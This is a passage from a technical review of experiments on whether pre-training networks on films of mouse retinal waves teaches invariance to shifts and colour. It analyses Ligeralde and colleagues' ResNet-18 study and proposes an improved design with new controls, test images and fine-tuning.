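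A swap control avoids the main fault of shuffling because consistently wrong pairs are as easy to learn from as right ones. The Hebbian and predictive model reproduced the monkey result in a simulated network, so the design can be used outside the brain. With a network pre-trained on films of moving shapes, an experimenter would make object A turn into object B whenever it moves from the left to the centre, and leave it unchanged when it arrives from the right. If closeness in time shapes a layer's responses, its response to A on the left should become more similar to its response to B at the centre, but its response to A on the right should not. A network that had failed to train would show no difference between the two sides.

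## A complete test, worked through: retinal waves and a ResNet-18

Ligeralde and colleagues asked whether a mouse's retinal waves could prepare a network to recognise objects in photographs. Their study is a useful example of a complete test because it combined films of known content, a contrastive loss over time, shuffled controls, accuracy tests and measurements at every layer.

### The films and the pairs

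The real films show retinas from mice aged 8 to 11 days, recorded through a microscope. The mice carried a gene that makes the retina's output cells glow when active, and the camera took 12.5 frames a second for half an hour. If each of the four retinas supplied one such film, there were 90,000 frames in total. A program then kept only the stretches of continuous activity, called wave events, which left about 60,000 frames.

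The simulated films came from a published model of retinal waves. The experimenters matched the model's area to the real retinas and made the waves more frequent, which gave about 237,000 frames, or more than five hours of film. Real waves stop at the border of the retina, but the model's retina extends beyond the frame, so simulated waves can run off the edge of the frame. The first author's thesis, *Modeling Visual Cortical Development* (Ligeralde, 2023), gives the frame size as 32 × 32 pixels. Every frame entered the network as three identical colour channels.

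To build a batch, the program drew whole wave events at random until it had more than 3,000 frames. Consecutive frames of one event formed a positive pair, and all frames outside that event served as negatives. The loss never pushed apart frames of the same event, even non-consecutive ones. This avoids the problem described earlier, where a contrastive loss separates the two ends of one object's path. The study describes no crops or colour changes during pre-training. If there were none, any tolerance to shifts beyond what the architecture provides must come from the films.

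Paired frames were only 0.08 seconds apart. A wave hardly moves in that time, so both frames show it in almost the same place, while most negatives show waves elsewhere. Position therefore helps the network match the pair, and encoding it lowers the loss. The network should still learn to tolerate small shifts, because its response has to stay steady between paired frames. It could learn to tolerate large shifts only indirectly, through the chain of neighbouring frames.

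*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, the 2026 study of transformers trained on simulated waves, wrongly lists this work among earlier studies that used static images, had no unsupervised temporal learning and concentrated on the primary visual cortex. Ligeralde and colleagues trained on films, used closeness in time as the only training signal and measured nine layers of a deep network. Their objective is closely related to that of the transformers, whose positive pairs came from windows of three frames. The description does fit the other neural-network study on the list, in which a network learned to classify single frames by the simulator's settings.

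### Nine conditions and three tasks

The experimenters used the films of real and simulated waves in their original form and in the three shuffled versions described earlier, which gave eight pre-trained conditions. An untrained ResNet-18 was the ninth. They ran each condition from three sets of random starting weights. Pre-training lasted 100 passes through the film and used a projection head with three layers of 8,192 units, which they discarded afterwards.

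They then froze the network and trained a linear readout from its 512 final features to ten classes. Each task had 50,000 labelled training images and 10,000 test images.

- In the classification task, the readout named the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph.
- In the shift task, it identified which of ten photographs an image came from. The ten came from different classes of CIFAR-100, and the program made 5,000 training copies and 1,000 test copies of each, moved at random by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically.
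- The colour task used the same ten photographs, but changed their saturation, brightness, contrast and hue by 50 to 100% instead of moving them.

The readout was trained on shifted copies, so the shift task measures separability rather than online invariance. If the shifts are whole numbers of pixels, each photograph has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible copies. 5,000 random draws would cover nearly all of them, so about 99% of the test images would be identical to a training image.

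High accuracy would still mean that the layer arranges the copies of each photograph in an orderly way, because a linear classifier with 512 features can fit arbitrary labels for only about 1,000 pictures, and there are nearly 11,000 distinct ones here. But the layer doesn't have to respond to the copies alike. The pixel layer in the earlier four-pixel example would pass a test of this kind without any invariance.

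The largest shifts also remove most of the picture. A copy moved 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically keeps only a quarter of the photograph. A copy moved 16 pixels left shares nothing with one moved 16 pixels right, so no network could learn from the picture alone that these two belong together. The readout can classify both only because it was trained on both halves with the same label.

### What the readouts scored

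The study plots its accuracies and describes them by rank. On the shift task, networks pre-trained on the original waves improved most over the untrained network, and those pre-trained on pixel-shuffled waves improved moderately. Networks trained on frames in random order, with or without shuffled pixels, did worse than the untrained network. On the classification and colour tasks, networks pre-trained on the original waves did only slightly better than all the others.

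The comparison with the untrained network is the strongest result, since it shows that pre-training on films that contained no photographs improved a frozen network's features for photographs. Ligeralde and colleagues also conclude that the waves' shapes and their order are both necessary, because shuffling either led to poor separability. Their results support the claim about order better than the claim about shapes, since pre-training on pixel-shuffled waves still worked better than no pre-training.

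The gain from pixel-shuffled films probably comes from total activity, which still changes smoothly in them. A network that learned to respond to total activity would respond to a photograph's overall brightness, which changes little under a small shift. Brightness alone could be enough to distinguish some of the ten photographs.

The low scores of the networks trained on frames in random order are weak evidence that temporal order taught the other networks to tolerate shifts. As the earlier argument about log n shows, the loss gave the networks trained on shuffled frames almost nothing to learn. A network can reach the lowest expected loss by giving every frame a response perpendicular to all the others, and a projection head with 8,192 outputs has room for that in a batch of about 3,000 frames. Ligeralde and colleagues also seem to have shuffled each film only once, so a network could lower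 the loss further by memorising which unrelated frames went together. In either case it would learn to tell frames apart instead of grouping them. Ligeralde and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that these networks learned links between distant frames that hindered the later task.

The small gain on the colour task isn't evidence of colour invariance, because the films had no hue and the task also changed brightness and contrast, which do vary in a film of glowing cells. The experimenters had expected no advantage on this task and suggest that the network learned about edges and curves from the waves, which helps with any photograph.

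### The layers

To measure manifold geometry, the experimenters recorded responses at nine points in the ResNet-18, after successive ReLU steps. They used 50 manifolds of 20 images each, which puts the lower bound on capacity at 0.1. Each shift manifold contained copies of one CIFAR-100 photograph moved by up to 3 pixels, and each colour manifold contained 20 recoloured copies of one photograph. Each class manifold contained the 20 photographs that a well-trained classifier had assigned to that class most confidently.

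Capacity rose with depth only for the shift manifolds, and only after pre-training on the original or pixel-shuffled waves. The table gives the results for shifted images. Its last two columns show much the same pattern for the other two kinds of manifold. Real and simulated waves gave similar results.

| Pre-training film | Capacity | Radius and dimension | Centre correlation | Participation ratio |
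|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original waves | Rises most with depth | Both lower | Lower than untrained | Moderate, above untrained |
| Pixels shuffled | Rises | Only the radius is lower | Higher than with original waves | Falls to near 1 |
| Frames shuffled, with or without pixels | Hardly changes with depth | No comparable fall | Lowest | Very high |

In the top row, capacity rises while radius and dimension both fall, the pattern described earlier as direct evidence of greater invariance. This result is for 3-pixel shifts, which leave at least 82% of the photograph in the frame. The accuracy task used shifts more than five times as large, so the capacity results can't directly explain its scores. They are consistent with a loss that pairs frames differing by a small movement.

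Capacity for the class manifolds stayed near 0.1 in every network and at every layer. No network grouped the members of a class better than it would group unrelated pictures, even with photographs chosen to be typical of their class. The slight gain on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something else. Ligeralde and colleagues point to the lower centre correlation and higher participation ratio, which appeared for all three kinds of manifold. These can't fully explain the gain, because the networks trained on shuffled frames had even lower correlations and even higher ratios, yet did worse.

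Capacity for recoloured photographs fell from layer to layer in all the networks. In the network trained on simulated waves, the theory overestimated capacity at the last layer, where it gave a relatively high value and simulation gave a lower one. Ligeralde reports a similar overestimate for that network's class manifolds and suggests inspecting the anchor points to find the cause. Because simulation takes a lot of computation, the experimenters ran it only at the last of the nine layers. The curves for the earlier layers, including the rising curve for shifts, are therefore only theoretical estimates.

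They also treated the waves as objects, with 50 wave events of 50 frames each. Networks trained on the original waves separated these events best, which confirms that pre-training achieved its objective. For the other networks, the simulated capacity was unstable at the last layer, possibly because that layer has too few features. The lower bound for 50 frames is 2/50 = 0.04, and measuring a capacity that low with 50 events requires 1,250 features, but the last layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512 channels. The experimenters switched to the projection head, which has enough features.

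A smaller experiment in the thesis further supports the idea that the waves' shapes matter. Ligeralde trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on real or simulated waves, using a Hebbian rule in which only the most active unit learns, and then trained a classifier on handwritten digits. The control had the same learned weights, shuffled within each unit. All the networks did about equally well on clean digits, but with random pixels flipped, those with intact weights kept more of their accuracy and had higher capacity. This control is cleaner than a shuffled film because only the arrangement of the weights differs. The digits never moved, so the experiment tested resistance to noise, not to shifts.

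### An improved version

A better test would keep the architecture, the loss and the layer measurements of Ligeralde and colleagues, but change the films, the controls and the test images. It can use simulated waves, since the group found no clear difference between real and simulated ones, though they didn't compare the two directly. *retinalwaves* (2014) provides public code for the simulation.

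1. Simulate a retina larger than the frame, and cut two films from it, each 64 × 64 pixels. In one, the frame stays still and the waves travel across it. In the other, the frame follows the centre of each wave, so the same waves grow, fade and change outline but stay in the middle. Use only events with a single wave. Before any training, measure how far the centre of activity moves between paired frames and over a whole event.

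2. Make a third film in which each wave starts with a random hue and passes through the whole colour circle in about a second, at constant brightness. Only this film contains a colour change, so it shows whether the same objective can teach a second invariance.

3. Pair frames up to 1, 4 or 12 frames apart, which is 0.08, 0.32 or 0.96 seconds. With the longest gap, paired frames differ clearly in position, and in the third film they can have any two hues. Choose the gap for the main comparison in advance.

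4. Pre-train the networks in the table below, with five sets of starting weights each and the same number of training steps. If two conditions were really equal, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other in 1 case out of 20 by chance. With five runs each, it is 1 in 252. Draw new test photographs for each run as well, because the original study used the same ten photographs for every network, and its spread across runs says nothing about other photographs.

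| Pre-training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the architecture provides |
| Travelling waves, with each of the three gaps | The condition under test |
| Waves that the frame follows | Removes travel, keeps changes of outline |
| Single frames, each altered twice by noise and brightness | Removes time, keeps a usable training signal |
| Travelling waves, frames reshuffled on every pass | Removes closeness in time |
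| Travelling waves with changing hue | Adds a colour change |
| Photographs, cropped and recoloured | Shows how much is attainable |

The photographs add a comparison missing from the original study, which had no network trained on images. Without it, it is unclear whether a gain over random weights is most of what a ResNet-18 can learn about shifts or only a small part. Excluding the untrained network, the table covers eight kinds of pre-training, with 40 runs in total.

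5. Place each 32 × 32 test photograph on a 64 × 64 canvas, so that a shift of 16 pixels in any direction leaves it whole. Use 50 photographs that no network has trained on. At each of the nine layers, measure the corrected similarity, the simulated capacity and the participation ratio for shifts of up to 3, 8 and 16 pixels. Measure changes of hue separately, at constant brightness.

6. Train a linear readout on the 50 photographs in the centre of the canvas only, with a little noise for variety. Test it on a grid of 11 × 11 positions, three pixels apart. A spacing of four pixels would line up with the network's strides and flatter it. Train a second readout on copies at all positions, as in the original study, and a third to predict the position itself. Repeat the one-position test with hue, training on the original colours and testing on all of them.

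7. Fine-tune every network on CIFAR-10 photographs in the centre of the canvas, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels, and then repeat steps 5 and 6. The original study had no fine-tuning, so it couldn't test whether the labelled stage erases what the waves taught. Train other copies from scratch for as many steps as pre-training and fine-tuning take together. Record accuracy throughout training, because the advantage that May and colleagues found for wave-trained networks was only temporary.

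"Video pre-training makes networks invariant" combines four claims, and each then has its own result. The table uses shifts as the example.

| Claim | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| The film contains the transformation | Paired frames differ in position by several pixels, and most waves cross at least 16 pixels | Paired frames hardly differ in position, or most waves fade where they began |
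| The objective turns it into invariance | Before fine-tuning, travelling waves beat both the followed waves and the single frames at positions the readout never trained on, and corrected similarity rises too | The followed waves do as well, or the gain appears only when the readout trains on every position |
| The invariance survives supervised training | After fine-tuning, accuracy at the edge of the grid stays above that of networks trained from scratch | Accuracy at the edge falls to the level of networks trained from scratch |
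| The invariance helps on a task | Networks pre-trained on travelling waves need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy on shifted photographs, after equal total training | They need as many labels as the others, or the followed waves save just as many |

For their larger shifts, Ligeralde and colleagues found a gain when the readout was trained on every position. Here, such a gain would count as evidence of invariance only if the one-position readout also improved. If only the readout trained on all positions improves, and the third readout can still predict position accurately, the films have probably made the layer more orderly without making it invariant to position. That would still help a later task with labelled examples at many positions, but not one that shows each object in a single place.

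The hue film provides another check on the second claim. If the objective works as intended, networks trained on changing hues should tolerate hue better than networks trained on grey waves, and networks trained on travelling waves should tolerate shifts better than those trained on followed waves. If grey waves improve tolerance of hue as much as changing hues do, the improvement comes from some general effect of pre-training, such as stronger responses to edges, rather than from the transformation in the film.
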